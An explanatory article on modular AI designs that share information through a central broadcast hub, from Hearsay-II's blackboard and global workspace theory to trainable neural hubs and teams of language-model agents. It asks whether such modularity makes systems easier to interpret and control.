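# Modular AI architectures with a central broadcast hub, and whether modularity helps interpretability and control

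## What is a modular architecture with a central broadcast hub?

A modular AI architecture with a central broadcast hub is a design in which the specialised parts of a system, called modules, exchange information through one shared store, the hub, rather than through private links. Each module has its own parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets in a neural network), inputs or memory, and it influences other modules only through defined channels. The hub has limited capacity, so only some of what the modules produce can enter it at any moment. The hub then sends its contents to all the modules at once, an operation called broadcast.

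The idea began in speech-recognition software in the 1970s and entered psychology in the 1980s as a theory of human consciousness. It later returned to engineering in brain simulations, software agents and, more recently, neural networks with trainable hubs and teams of language models. Architectures of this kind are usually compared with a monolithic network, a single neural network that designers train as a whole without dividing it into modules.

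The design attracts interest partly because it may help with oversight. Interpretability is the extent to which people can find out what a system computes internally and check that account. Control is people's ability to predict, change, limit or stop what the system does. A system should be easier to interpret and control if its parts have known jobs and all their messages pass through one point. This argument is plausible but untested until someone examines the inside of such a system, and the oldest examples give reasons for both optimism and doubt.

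### The blackboard system

These architectures descend from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that Carnegie Mellon University began in 1973 under a five-year programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a correct interpretation for 90 per cent of test sentences. The design suited speech because no single body of knowledge is enough to determine what somebody said. A listener may be unable to tell from the sound alone whether somebody said "till Bob rings", "tell Bob brings" or one of two other phrases, and needs grammar or context to rule some of them out.

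The program had three components. Knowledge sources were independent programs, each with one kind of expertise, such as classifying sounds, recognising words or parsing phrases. The blackboard was a database that all of them could read and change. It held hypotheses, or partial guesses about the utterance, on levels that ran from short acoustic segments through syllables and words to whole phrases. Each hypothesis had a label, a position in time and a credibility rating. The control component determined which knowledge source ran next.

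Knowledge sources never called one another. Each had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. When a knowledge source posted or changed a hypothesis, a monitor program queued every knowledge source whose condition the change might satisfy. A scheduler then estimated how useful each queued item would be and ran the one with the highest priority, and the cycle began again. The priority depended on how credible the triggering hypotheses were, what changes the action would probably make to the board, and how good the best existing hypotheses already were for that stretch of the utterance.

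Erman and colleagues followed one 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through the process. One knowledge source cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 phone-like templates. Another grouped the segments into syllable classes, typically with three to eight rivals for each syllable. The syllables triggered a word-finder, which looked them up in a pronunciation dictionary and usually proposed about 50 of the 1,011 words at each position. Other knowledge sources strung words into sequences, parsed the sequences as phrases, predicted which words could come before or after a promising phrase, and checked those predictions against the sound. Processing ended when a complete sentence had a high enough rating or the program ran out of resources.

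Hearsay-II already had benefits that people still hope to get from modules. Different people could write, test and modify knowledge sources separately, so a phonetician did not have to understand the grammar program. The team built different versions of the system by adding or removing knowledge sources, and tried quite different search strategies by changing only the knowledge source that set the focus of the search.

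The blackboard worked well for communication between knowledge sources but badly for the work inside each one. Most knowledge sources kept private data structures. For example, the word recogniser used its own specialised networks, and the program that assembled word sequences used a large table of which words could be neighbours. The team's attempts to move this internal work onto the blackboard either failed or made the program intolerably slow. As a result, anyone reading the blackboard could see each module's conclusions but little of how the module had reached them.

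HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon program, outperformed Hearsay-II. It compiled its knowledge of sentences, words and sounds into one enormous network of states and searched that network for the path closest to the speech signal. On the same tasks and test data, HARPY was more accurate and faster, and it was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's specification. Erman and colleagues gave three probable reasons. HARPY was efficient enough to keep weak candidates alive for longer, so it discarded the right answer less often. It had better rules for how words run together, which they called an accident of development history, and its builders had debugged and tuned it far more. Only the first reason has much to do with architecture, so the comparison does not settle whether one integrated system beats a modular one. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, predicted that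 tasks requiring more complex kinds of knowledge would not fit HARPY's single network so easily.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars applied this architecture to the study of the mind, most fully in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. In *The conscious access hypothesis* (2002), he credited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, and the tradition they began. Newell and his co-workers, he wrote, were the first to show that specialised knowledge sources with a common workspace could solve problems that none could solve alone. Baars's contribution was to connect the workspace with consciousness, which nobody in that tradition had done. He started from pairs of matched mental processes, one conscious and one not. In *An interview with Bernard J. Baars* (2005), he told Thomas Ramsøy that the conscious member of each pair always has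 a remarkably small capacity and an extremely wide range of contents. A person can attend to almost anything, but only to very little at a time. An architecture with many specialists and one narrow shared channel would produce that pattern.

As a design, the theory comes to four commitments.

1. Many specialised processors work in parallel. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides on the theory, gives face recognition and spatial orientation as examples.
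2. Access to the workspace is limited, and processors compete for it. At any given moment a single coalition of processors, a group whose outputs go together, gets its content in.
3. The workspace broadcasts that content to all the other processors.
4. The receiving processors use it: to store a memory, guide a movement, evaluate a situation or put it into words.

"Compete" is a term of art here. It means that some selection rule compares the strength of the candidates and lets one through.

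Designers can most easily neglect the requirement that modules use what they receive. Copying a message to every module achieves nothing if the modules would have behaved the same way without it. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, described a simulated robot whose behaviour does depend on the broadcast. The robot stands among three coloured cylinders and can see only the one in front of it. A fast, reactive part of the controller proposes turning right. Before the robot moves, an internal loop uses learned associations to predict that a right turn would bring a red cylinder into view. Another component, modelled on the amygdala, has learned to rate red cylinders as bad, so the proposal weakens and turning left becomes the leading candidate. The loop runs again and predicts a blue cylinder, which is rated good, and the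 controller releases the movement. Within this loop, information passes from the workspace to several simulated brain areas and returns through a selection stage.

Shanahan likened the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and warned against thinking of it as a unit that stores or processes information. The definition of a hub as a shared store is looser. The difference matters little for reading the messages, since a channel has contents at each moment just as a store does. It matters more for where the computing happens. On Shanahan's view, the modules do all of it, so disabling the hub would remove their coordination but leave their separate skills intact.

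Hearsay-II kept many rival hypotheses on its blackboard at once, and its scheduler rationed processing time. In Baars's theory, the limited resource is the shared space itself, which holds one coalition at a time. An observer of such a workspace has less to read but cannot see the candidates that failed to get in. *Neuronal mechanisms of consciousness* describes the theory as a theatre, with a bright spot on the stage and an audience of specialised knowledge sources (also Hearsay-II's term) in the dark. Backstage, contextual systems shape what reaches the bright spot without entering it, so an observer would miss them too.

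Researchers still dispute whether the theory is right about human consciousness. Engineers don't need to resolve this, because the four commitments describe a way of organising information that may help a machine even if the theory is wrong about humans.

### The Dehaene–Changeux model and LIDA

It was unclear how a brain could carry out the functions Baars had described, since no single brain area receives connections from all the others. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, scattered over many areas in varying proportions, while specialised processors with mostly local connections do the routine work. The workspace neurons excite one another so strongly that one pattern suddenly takes over and suppresses the rest, so only one content is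 active at a time. They also send signals back down that amplify some processors and silence others. In the model, a processor unit's activity is sigmoid(A × F(D)), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, A sums the unit's ordinary inputs, and D sums the signals descending from the workspace. F is 1 when D is zero, falls towards 0 when D is strongly negative and rises towards 2 when D is strongly positive. The hub therefore scales the inputs that a module already receives, from almost nothing to almost double.

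Dehaene and colleagues tested the model on the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in green ink. The simulated network could read words or name plain colours through direct connections, without the workspace. When the task changed to naming the ink colour of a conflicting word, the network made errors at first. Activity among the workspace units varied for roughly 30 trials, then settled into a pattern that amplified the colour input and suppressed the word. After that, any lapse in workspace activity immediately led to an error. With practice, the direct connections for colour grew stronger and those for words weaker, until the network answered correctly without workspace activity.

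That ending is awkward for interpretability, because someone monitoring only the hub would have seen plenty of activity while the network was learning the task and none once it had mastered it. As with HARPY, a well-understood task may not need the hub, and a direct route can be quicker. A second problem is that runs with different initial connections all settled, after about 5 to 50 trials, on a pattern that did the same job, but the pattern's details varied. Someone who had worked out the code in one copy of the network would have had to start again with the next.

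LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) is the fullest attempt to turn Baars's theory into software. Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed it from IDA, a program they had written for the US Navy to assign sailors to new posts. LIDA runs in cycles, about ten a second. Suppose a LIDA robot is sweeping a floor when a smoke alarm goes off. Feature detectors in its sensory memory respond to the pitch and loudness, and a perceptual memory combines these into the category "alarm". The percept enters a preparatory workspace, where it calls up related memories to form a model of the current situation. Small special-purpose programs called attention codelets pick out portions of that model and form coalitions, perhaps one around the alarm and another around an unswept corner. The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and the system broadcasts the content of the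 winner. The various memories learn from the broadcast, and procedural memory proposes actions that fit it, such as leaving the room or calling the owner. An action-selection module chooses one, and a last module turns the choice into movements. Fan and Lan (2026) catalogue mechanisms from ten such architectures in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* and note that the outcome of a broadcast also affects which contents get in later, so a LIDA agent learns what to let into its hub as well as what to do with it.

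### The contrast with a monolithic network

People chose the parts of the systems above, but any division of labour in a monolithic network arises during training. Training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the error in the final output. The designers know the network's full layout but may not know which part handles, for example, French grammar.

A hub also reduces the number of links needed to connect more than three modules. Linking each of n modules directly to every other takes n × (n − 1) one-way links, while a hub takes 2n, since each module needs one link in and one link out. Ten modules need 90 direct links or 20 through a hub, and a hundred need 9,900 or 200. Adding an eleventh module to a system of ten takes 20 new direct links or 2 through a hub, which is much of why engineers expect hub systems to be easy to extend. Modules that share a hub need a common message format,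 whereas 90 direct links could in principle use 90 different formats. All messages also pass through one store with limited capacity, so some are delayed or lost, and a fault there affects every module.

Today's language models use the transformer, a network design that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
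|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity | Separation in the wiring: many connections within a module, few between modules | Two groups of 100 neurons have dense links inside each group and five links across |
| Functional specialisation | Separation in the work: each module performs a distinct, identifiable job | One group detects shapes and the other detects colours |
| Residual stream | The vector at each token position of a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to | An early layer adds a signal for "plural noun", and a later layer reads it to choose the verb form |
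| Superposition | Storage of more concepts than there are neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts | One neuron responds both to French text and to chess notation |
| Ablation | Switching off a part or channel to see what the system loses | With its vision module off, a robot can still plan a route but cannot name a colour |
| Transplant | Replacing an internal message with the one the system produced on a different input | A system looks at a cat while its hub holds the message from a picture of a dog, and it answers "dog" |

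Structural modularity (how the parts of a system are connected) is easy to confuse with functional specialisation (what each part does), and much of the argument for modular systems depends on the distinction. Designers can guarantee how the parts are connected but not how they divide the work. Two groups of neurons with almost no connections between them may each learn half of every task, or both may learn the same task.

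The residual stream resembles a hub, since every layer can read it and write to it. But it is wide, and its design doesn't make layers compete to write to it, so we need experiments to find out whether ordinary language models develop anything closer to a workspace. Superposition is the main reason the residual stream's vectors are hard to interpret. A neuron that responds to several concepts (a polysemantic neuron) has no single meaning. Modularity doesn't automatically prevent this. A narrow hub might even make it worse, because training may pack many kinds of message together to fit them into a small space.

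Ablation shows that the system depends on a part, though performance may drop only because the remaining parts had never run without it. Transplant shows what information a message carries, but in the cat-and-dog case it doesn't show how much the receiver did. The receiver may have passed on an answer that another module had already computed (relay), or it may have combined the message with its own knowledge (recombination). Only recombination would show modules solving together a problem that none could solve alone, which was the original purpose of the blackboard.

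### Three claims to test

People who favour modular systems for safety reasons often speak of transparency in general. Their argument is easier to test as three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

One claim is that each module has a job that people can name. This was true in Hearsay-II because a programmer wrote each knowledge source for a purpose. It is not guaranteed for modules that learn, where a label such as "vision module" may describe only what the designers intended. If the claim holds, switching off a module should remove one recognisable ability and leave the others mostly intact. Small losses across all abilities would be evidence against the claim, as would finding the same ability in several modules.

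Another claim is that the system's internal traffic passes through one point that people can inspect. This holds only if the messages that determine behaviour go through the hub and people can read them. In the Stroop simulation, those messages no longer went through the hub once the network had practised enough. The words on Hearsay-II's blackboard were English words with ratings attached, but a trained hub holds vectors, which may mean nothing to a human reader even if every module can use them. The appropriate test is whether someone who has read the hub can predict what the system will do next, and whether changing a message changes the behaviour as their reading implies.

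The last claim is that people can intervene by testing, replacing or blocking parts one at a time. Hearsay-II's builders did test and swap parts, which was easier because every knowledge source used the same format for hypotheses. In a trained system the modules adapt to one another, so a replacement may produce messages that the rest cannot use, and a module that passes its tests alone may behave differently when connected to the others. It is hardest to show that blocking works. An operator who closes a module's channel to the hub wants to remove a particular ability while the rest of the system keeps working, and must also be sure that the information cannot get through by another route, including one that further training might open.

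## How is a broadcast hub built into a neural network?

Hearsay-II's programmers wrote its scheduling rules and message format by hand, but a network with a trainable hub has to learn both. Training estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A hard rule such as "admit module 3 and ignore the rest" is difficult to learn this way, because a tiny change in a module's score usually leaves the same winner and the same error. Most designs therefore use soft selection, which admits every candidate to a degree that training can raise or lower.

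A hub can be trained together with its modules or used to connect networks that are already trained. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) took the first approach in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, so that a common message format would develop during training. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed the second, teaching separately trained networks to translate into a common code. Only the second approach lets researchers know a module's function, such as recognising images, before connecting it to the hub.

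### Competing to write, then reading

Goyal and colleagues' hub is a small table of numbers, M. Each row is a slot, a vector that holds one message, and most of their networks had between two and ten slots. A second table, R, has a row for the current state of each module. They put the hub into several kinds of network, and what counts as a module depends on the network. In a transformer, each position in the input is a module, such as one patch of an image. Positions have their own inputs but share their parameters, so nothing makes any one of them specialize. In their recurrent networks, which take input step by step and carry a state forward, each module has its own parameters and could specialize.

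Writing uses attention, the operation by which transformers move information between positions. Each slot produces a query, a vector that describes what the slot is set to take in. Each module produces a key, which describes its message, and a value, which is the message. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, and a higher score means a better match:

Q = M × Wq, K = R × Wk, V = R × Wv

new content = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

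Wq, Wk and Wv are learned tables. The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of K, so the multiplication compares every query with every key. d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by √d stops scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries.

Modules compete for a slot through the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each module's score and divides each result by the total. This gives positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose three modules have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the messages were the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the slot would receive 6.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 14.2. This is a blend that no module sent, so someone reading the slot also has to look at the weights to learn which module contributed most.

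A stricter version, top-k, keeps only the k highest scores and applies softmax to those. With k = 2, the weights in the example become 0.73 and 0.27, and the slot receives 12.7. With k = 1, the slot receives only the highest-scoring module's message, 10. Selection runs separately for each slot, so different slots can admit different modules at the same time. This hub can therefore hold more than Baars's workspace, which holds a single coalition.

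New content doesn't simply overwrite the old. Two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the modules' inputs and the slot's previous content, control the mixture:

M(now) = I × tanh(new content) + F × M(before)

The tanh function squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. If a slot held 0.5 and the squeezed new content is 0.8, an input gate I of 0.9 and a forget gate F of 0.2 give the slot a new value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A slot can therefore keep some content from earlier steps, or from earlier layers in a transformer.

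Reading is attention in the opposite direction. Each module, with state h, now produces the query, and the slots m₁, m₂ and so on supply keys and values through another set of learned tables, Uq, Uk and Uv:

sⱼ = softmax over the slots of (h × Uq) · (mⱼ × Uk) / √d

new h = h + the sum over all slots of sⱼ × (mⱼ × Uv)

After this step each module runs its ordinary update, and the cycle starts again. The broadcast consists in every module being able to read every slot. Modules with different queries receive different mixtures of the slots' contents, and each adds its mixture to its existing state. The equations don't determine how much this addition affects the module, and training could make the effect decisive or negligible.

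A hub reduces the number of attention scores, much as it reduces the number of links. If each of n modules attends to every other, the network computes n² scores. A hub with m slots needs n × m scores for writing and the same number for reading. One of the tasks below uses images of 256 patches and a hub of 8 slots, so all-pairs attention would need 65,536 scores and the hub about 4,096. Doubling the number of patches would quadruple the scores for all-pairs attention but only double them for the hub. There is no saving when there are nearly as many slots as modules.

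### Results with the shared workspace

Goyal and colleagues expected a narrow hub to help most where only a few parts of the input matter. In their simplest test, transformers classified whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle, in images where most patches were empty. The version with a hub learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the ordinary transformer. It also outperformed the Set Transformer, an earlier design that passes information through a few fixed points. They found the same pattern on questions about coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the red one.

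They also tested changes to the design on this second task. Wiping the hub at every layer made learning much slower, so the hub's memory of earlier layers was useful. Replacing the hub with two rounds of all-pairs attention, which can also combine information from more than two modules, gave clearly worse results. Because they trained a new network without the feature each time, these experiments show whether the feature helps training find a good solution. They don't show how much a trained network relies on the feature, which ablation would measure.

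A harder task, CATER, uses videos of objects that slide around and cover one another, and the network must identify which of 36 grid cells holds a particular object at the end. The ordinary transformer was right 70.83 per cent of the time and the best hub version 71.33 per cent. The reported spreads were 0.44 and 0.34 points, so the gain is about as large as the noise. The input was only ten chunks of video and the hub had eight slots, so the hub was barely a bottleneck. By the count above, it needs 160 scores, compared with 100 for all-pairs attention.

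Hub size strongly affected performance when the task was to predict the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues added a hub to SCOFF, an existing modular network, and measured how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different slots, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.276 without a hub, 0.154 with 2 hub slots, 0.487 with 4, 0.915 with 5, 0.891 with 8, and 0.351 with 10. Prediction errors followed the same pattern. Goyal and colleagues interpreted the drop at 10 slots as support for limited capacity, which is reasonable, though the drop at 2 slots shows that a hub can also be too small. The theory does not predict the good range, so designers have to search for it.

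In the experiment most relevant to whether modules take on jobs that people can name, a network had to generate pictures of four handwritten digits side by side, pixel by pixel. The network was based on TIMs, a transformer that divides some of its layers into four mechanisms with separate parameters. In the original TIMs, one mechanism was active for every pixel. With a hub between the mechanisms, one became active mainly at the digits, another in the gaps between neighbouring digits, and another above and below them. Test error also fell from 0.000050 to 0.000042, compared with 0.000058 for an undivided transformer. Digits, gaps, and the space above and below are the kind of labels that people hope for, but the evidence is a set of activity maps for four example images, and the description covers three of the four mechanisms. The maps show where a mechanism was active, but not what it contributed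 or what would go wrong without it.

The hub also handled less of the communication in that network than it appears to in the diagram. It linked the mechanisms within each position, while each mechanism used ordinary attention to exchange information between positions. The first two and last two of the eight layers were not divided into mechanisms.

In the remaining tests, a recurrent network of ten modules learned one Atari game and then another. Over 36 pairs of games, the hub raised the median score by 13 per cent on the first game and 11 per cent on the second. Goyal and colleagues attributed this to a better division of knowledge among modules, but did not examine the modules to check. When predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, plain TIMs did badly. The hub improved them, most of all when only two mechanisms could write to it at a time, but the comparison did not include an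 ordinary transformer.

### Joining networks that already have jobs

VanRullen and Kanai proposed connecting existing networks that work well for vision, speech, language and movement through a global latent workspace. Each network has a latent space, an internal layer that represents the main features of its input as a vector, with similar inputs close together. A language network cannot use a vision network's vector for a tiger, so the workspace is an intermediate space with learned translators to and from each network's latent space.

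Translators between modules can be trained on matched examples, such as photographs with captions, but for many pairs of modules few exist. VanRullen and Kanai therefore borrowed cycle-consistency from machine translation, where a sentence translated from English into French and back should match the original. This can be checked without any professional translations. The method works because languages describe the same world, so "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "machine" in both. VanRullen and Kanai expected the same to hold, roughly, between senses.

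Their plan for controlling access to the workspace resembles the query-and-key attention above. The workspace would issue a query that reflects the current task, and modules with a matching key would connect to it. Very strong or surprising inputs would have a "master key" that matches any query. The workspace would also keep an internal copy of each module's latent space. If a vision module recognised a tiger, the workspace would broadcast this by immediately translating it into every module's code, so the word "tiger" and a plan to run away would both appear among the internal copies. But the system would say the word or run only if its speech or movement module were connected at that moment.

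VanRullen and Kanai's proposal was a roadmap with no experiments, and it left open the hardest question, which was what the attention system should learn to optimise. They listed several candidates, including reward and the accuracy of the system's own predictions, but chose none. They also noted that a new module would need its own internal copy, a way of producing keys, and translations to the rest of the workspace. An eleventh module may therefore need only two links through a hub, but those links still have to be trained.

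### Learning the translation from few examples

The first implementation came from VanRullen's group in Toulouse. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, connected one image network and one language network, both already trained and then frozen, meaning that their parameters no longer changed. Only the translators learned. Each side has an encoder e, which maps its latent vector into the hub, and a decoder d, which maps back out. With v for vision and t for text, an image x and its matching description y should satisfy four conditions. (Each condition also runs in the other direction, starting from text.)

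| Training goal | Condition | Needs matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | An image, sent through the hub and out as text, gives its description: dt(ev(x)) = y | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | An image and its description land at the same point in the hub, away from others: ev(x) = et(y) | Yes |
| Demi-cycle | An image, sent into the hub and back out, returns unchanged: dv(ev(x)) = x | No |
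| Full cycle | An image, translated to text and back, returns unchanged: dv(et(dt(ev(x)))) = x | No |

Training reduces a weighted sum of the four errors. Cycles alone cannot identify the correct mapping. For example, the letters a, b and c can be matched one to one with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in six ways, and in all six a round trip returns every item to itself. Specifying that a goes with 1 and c goes with 3 leaves only one possible matching. A few pairs can therefore determine a mapping once unpaired data have constrained its general shape.

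Devillers and colleagues measured how few matched pairs such a system needs. They first used small synthetic images of a single coloured shape, paired with lists of attributes such as position, size and colour. A system with cycle training and 5,000 matched pairs translated about as well as one without cycle training and 30,000 pairs. Cycle training reduced the number of pairs needed about 4.5-fold when English sentences replaced the lists, and about sevenfold when attribute lists were paired with images of a simulated factory. They then trained a classifier to pick the odd one out of three images and tested it on three descriptions. The skill transferred well only in systems with an aligned hub. On real photographs, a simple classifier applied to the hub identified the right one of 1,000 categories 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a version trained on alignment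 alone.

Each synthetic experiment was run only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The two modules never competed for access because only one was allowed to write at a time. The result about efficient translation is fairly secure, since it recurred on two synthetic datasets and with two kinds of description.

All the versions that Devillers and colleagues compared on the synthetic images had the same wiring, and the training goals determined whether a version had a hub. When they trained for translation alone, the image encoder and the text encoder developed unrelated codes, so the "hub" in the diagram was really two private channels. The alignment goal turned them into a shared space. An engineer would have to test the codes to tell whether one of these versions had a hub, because the wiring diagram is the same either way.

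### Acting on messages from another sense

In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024), Maytié, Devillers and colleagues used the aligned space to make decisions. They trained a hub on images and attribute lists, froze it, and then trained a policy (a network that chooses actions) by rewarding good actions. The policy received only the hub's contents. One task was to turn a simulated robot and drive it to a table, and the other was to move a shape to the middle of the picture and turn it upright. After learning from one kind of input, the policy had to act on the other without further training.

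With the full hub, the switch barely reduced performance in either direction on either task. It still worked when the hub had seen matched pairs for only a quarter of the factory data or a hundredth of the shapes data. A hub without cycle training and a hub trained only on alignment both failed to transfer in all four settings. AVAE, an earlier method that aligns the codes of two separate networks, succeeded in one of the four. Maytié and colleagues attributed the difference to the decoders, because a code trained only for alignment needs just enough information to match an image with its description, while a code from which a decoder must rebuild the original has to keep nearly everything.

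This result tells us a little about the system's internal representations as well as its performance. A policy that has never received an image code, yet acts correctly on one, shows that the two codes agree in whatever the policy uses. The test is close to swapping one code for the other inside the network. However, the system is a modest kind of hub, because only one encoder supplies the code and one policy reads it when the system acts. The decoders that make broadcast possible are used only during training.

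### Chaining steps through the hub

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, made a hub carry the intermediate results of a calculation. Their system adds two numbers and keeps the last digit of the sum. One number arrives as a digit, and the other as an instruction saying how much to add. There are three modules: one reads the digit, one adds 1 to whatever the hub holds, and one gives the answer. A router, which is a small recurrent network called an LSTM, sets a gate for each module at every step. Softmax makes the gates add up to 1, and the hub's next state is the weighted sum:

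hub(now) = g₁ × input message + g₂ × increment message + g₃ × output message

To add 3 to 2, the router should open the input gate, which puts 2 in the hub. It should then open the increment gate three times, which changes the hub's value to 3, then 4, then 5, and then open the output gate.

In the simplest version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the modules by hand and trained only the router, which learned the right sequence and scored 100 per cent. In a second version, the digit was a handwritten image, and they trained the system in stages, freezing each part before training the next. They trained the image network first, then the translators into and out of the hub, then the increment module (while supplying the correct gate sequence themselves), and finally the router. This version scored 90.0 per cent.

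They also left some instructions out of training and tested the system on those. The hub system beat an LSTM and a transformer in every condition but one, where training covered adding 1 to 7 and the test was adding 8. They concluded that the hub system had learned a procedure, whereas the others had memorised answers. That seems right, but the comparison used the version with hand-built modules, which included a perfect "add one" operation. The hub system had to learn only how many times to use it, while the others had to learn addition itself.

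Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen examined the hub's contents more closely than the other researchers did. They had trained a decoder to translate from hub to image, and they also used it to view what the hub held. In a trial that added 9 to 0, the images showed the hub counting from 0 to 9. After the system had answered, the router often kept incrementing and the images became meaningless, but this didn't affect the answer because the output gate was closed. Someone watching the hub would need to know which gates were open to tell which contents mattered.

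The router that controls the gates receives only the instruction, so its private state must track how many increments remain. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen found such a count when they examined that state. The hub never holds this count, so an observer who saw only a 4 there could not tell whether the system was about to answer 4 or go on to 5. The modules do not compete, because the router opens gates without regard to what the modules contain. The researchers suggested letting hub content influence the gates as a next step.

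Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a small learned selector to a frozen hub to choose among inputs when some were noisy or damaged. They tested it on the coloured shapes and on a dataset of films. The selector made the system more robust, with far fewer trainable parameters than attention systems trained end to end, and it transferred to a kind of input it had not been trained on. Freezing the hub also ensured that the improvement came from the selector, and not from the selector and hub adapting to each other during training.

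### Performance and the computation behind it

| System | Fixed by the designers | Learned | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Number of modules and slots, how many may write, position of the hub | Modules, queries, keys, values and gates, all together | Accuracy, learning speed, prediction error, game scores, activity maps |
| Devillers and colleagues | Frozen image and text networks, size of the hub, weights of the four goals | Encoders and decoders | Translation and alignment error by number of pairs, transfer to new tasks |
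| Maytié and colleagues | Frozen image network, then a frozen hub | Encoders and decoders, then the policy | Reward on the familiar input and on the other one |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, image version | Each module's role, order of training, gate sequence for training the increment module | All modules in stages, then the router | Accuracy, gates and hub contents over time |
| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | Frozen hub | Selector | Robustness to damaged inputs, transfer |

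Most of the last column is about the system's outputs, and a better score could have several internal explanations. The modules might combine their knowledge through the hub, as the theory intends. The hub might mainly discourage the network from memorising irrelevant detail during training, while the modules do nearly everything on their own. Or the hub might only relay answers.

Designs differ in how far they rule out these alternatives. In the adding system, the output module reads only the hub and the router never receives the digit, so the running total must pass through the hub. Replacing the 4 in the hub with a 7 just before the last increment should change the answer from 5 to 8. The networks of Goyal and colleagues don't guarantee that information passes through the hub, because each module adds the broadcast to its own state, and in TIMs the positions also exchange information by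 a separate route. Such a network could score well even if its hub carried very little information, and checking this would require ablating the slots of the trained network and transplanting their contents.

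## How do teams of language-model agents share a hub?

Language models already read and write English, so engineers can connect them through a hub of ordinary text. The modules don't need the trained translators that a hub of vectors requires. Each module is an agent, a language model with its own instructions and sometimes its own memory and tools, such as web search. A conventional program stores the shared text, calls the agents and copies their replies into the hub. The agents can be copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, and an engineer can replace one without retraining the rest.

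A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program broadcasts the hub's contents by pasting them into the prompt of each agent's next call.

### One cycle of Global Workspace Agents

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (large language models), proposed Global Workspace Agents (GWA), a design that closely follows Baars's theory. Shang wanted to fix two weaknesses of language models. They do nothing until prompted, and two copies that answer each other soon start agreeing and repeating themselves.

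The hub has four parts: a short-term memory of recent conclusions and exchanges, the current input, material from a long-term database, and a fixed statement of the system's character and aims, which the program reinserts at every cycle. Each cycle, which Shang calls a cognitive tick, has four phases.

1. **Perceive and retrieve.** The attention agent reads the question and the short-term memory, then lists one to three things worth recalling, such as how far the user rides. The program searches the database for them and adds what it finds to the hub.
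2. **Think.** The generator agent receives the whole hub and writes several self-contained answers from different angles. One might recommend cycling and another the train. The critic agent gives each answer a whole-number score from −5 to +5 and a comment of one or two sentences.
3. **Arbitrate.** The meta agent receives the hub, the answers and the critic's comments, and selects one answer. It need not take the one with the highest score, because Shang thought that a single number could miss distinctions that the comments capture. It also attaches a tag that marks the question as ready for a reply or in need of more thought.
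4. **Update.** The program adds the winning answer to short-term memory. If the tag calls for a reply, the response agent puts the answer into natural language for the user. If it calls for more thought, the question stays in the hub with a note that somebody is waiting.

If the tag is "more thought", the next cycle begins at once, and every agent's prompt now includes the last winner. If the tag marks a reply, the program waits for a new message. Shang presents the system as self-directed and seeds its memory with a short scene in a library so that it can start without a person. But the published algorithm waits for outside input even at the start, so on its own it only continues work on a question that somebody has already asked.

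The competition is also narrower than in Baars's theory, because one module, the generator, produces all the candidates and other modules judge them. Shang describes agents that monitor the hub and activate themselves when a broadcast requires their expertise, but the algorithm runs the same agents in the same order at every tick.

One more mechanism should keep the system from going round in circles. The program turns each winning thought into a vector, measures its distance from several clusters of thoughts, and converts the distances into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities, H, is near 0 when one cluster has almost all the probability, and larger when the probability is spread out. H then sets the generator's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is:

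temperature = base + α × e^(−βH)

With a base of 0.7, α = 0.5 and β = 2, the temperature is 1.2 when H is 0 and about 0.77 when H is 1, so low entropy makes the generator's answers less predictable. However, the equations calculate H for one thought at a time. A system that jumped between five sharply different topics would have a low H at every tick, and its temperature would rise even though it wasn't stuck. The algorithm feeds in several recent thoughts, but the equations don't specify how to combine them.

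Shang has published code but reports no experiments. It is still unknown whether repeated ticks give better answers than one long call to a single model, whether the temperature rule breaks deadlocks, and whether the meta agent chooses better than a rule that takes the top score.

### Triggering agents and polling them

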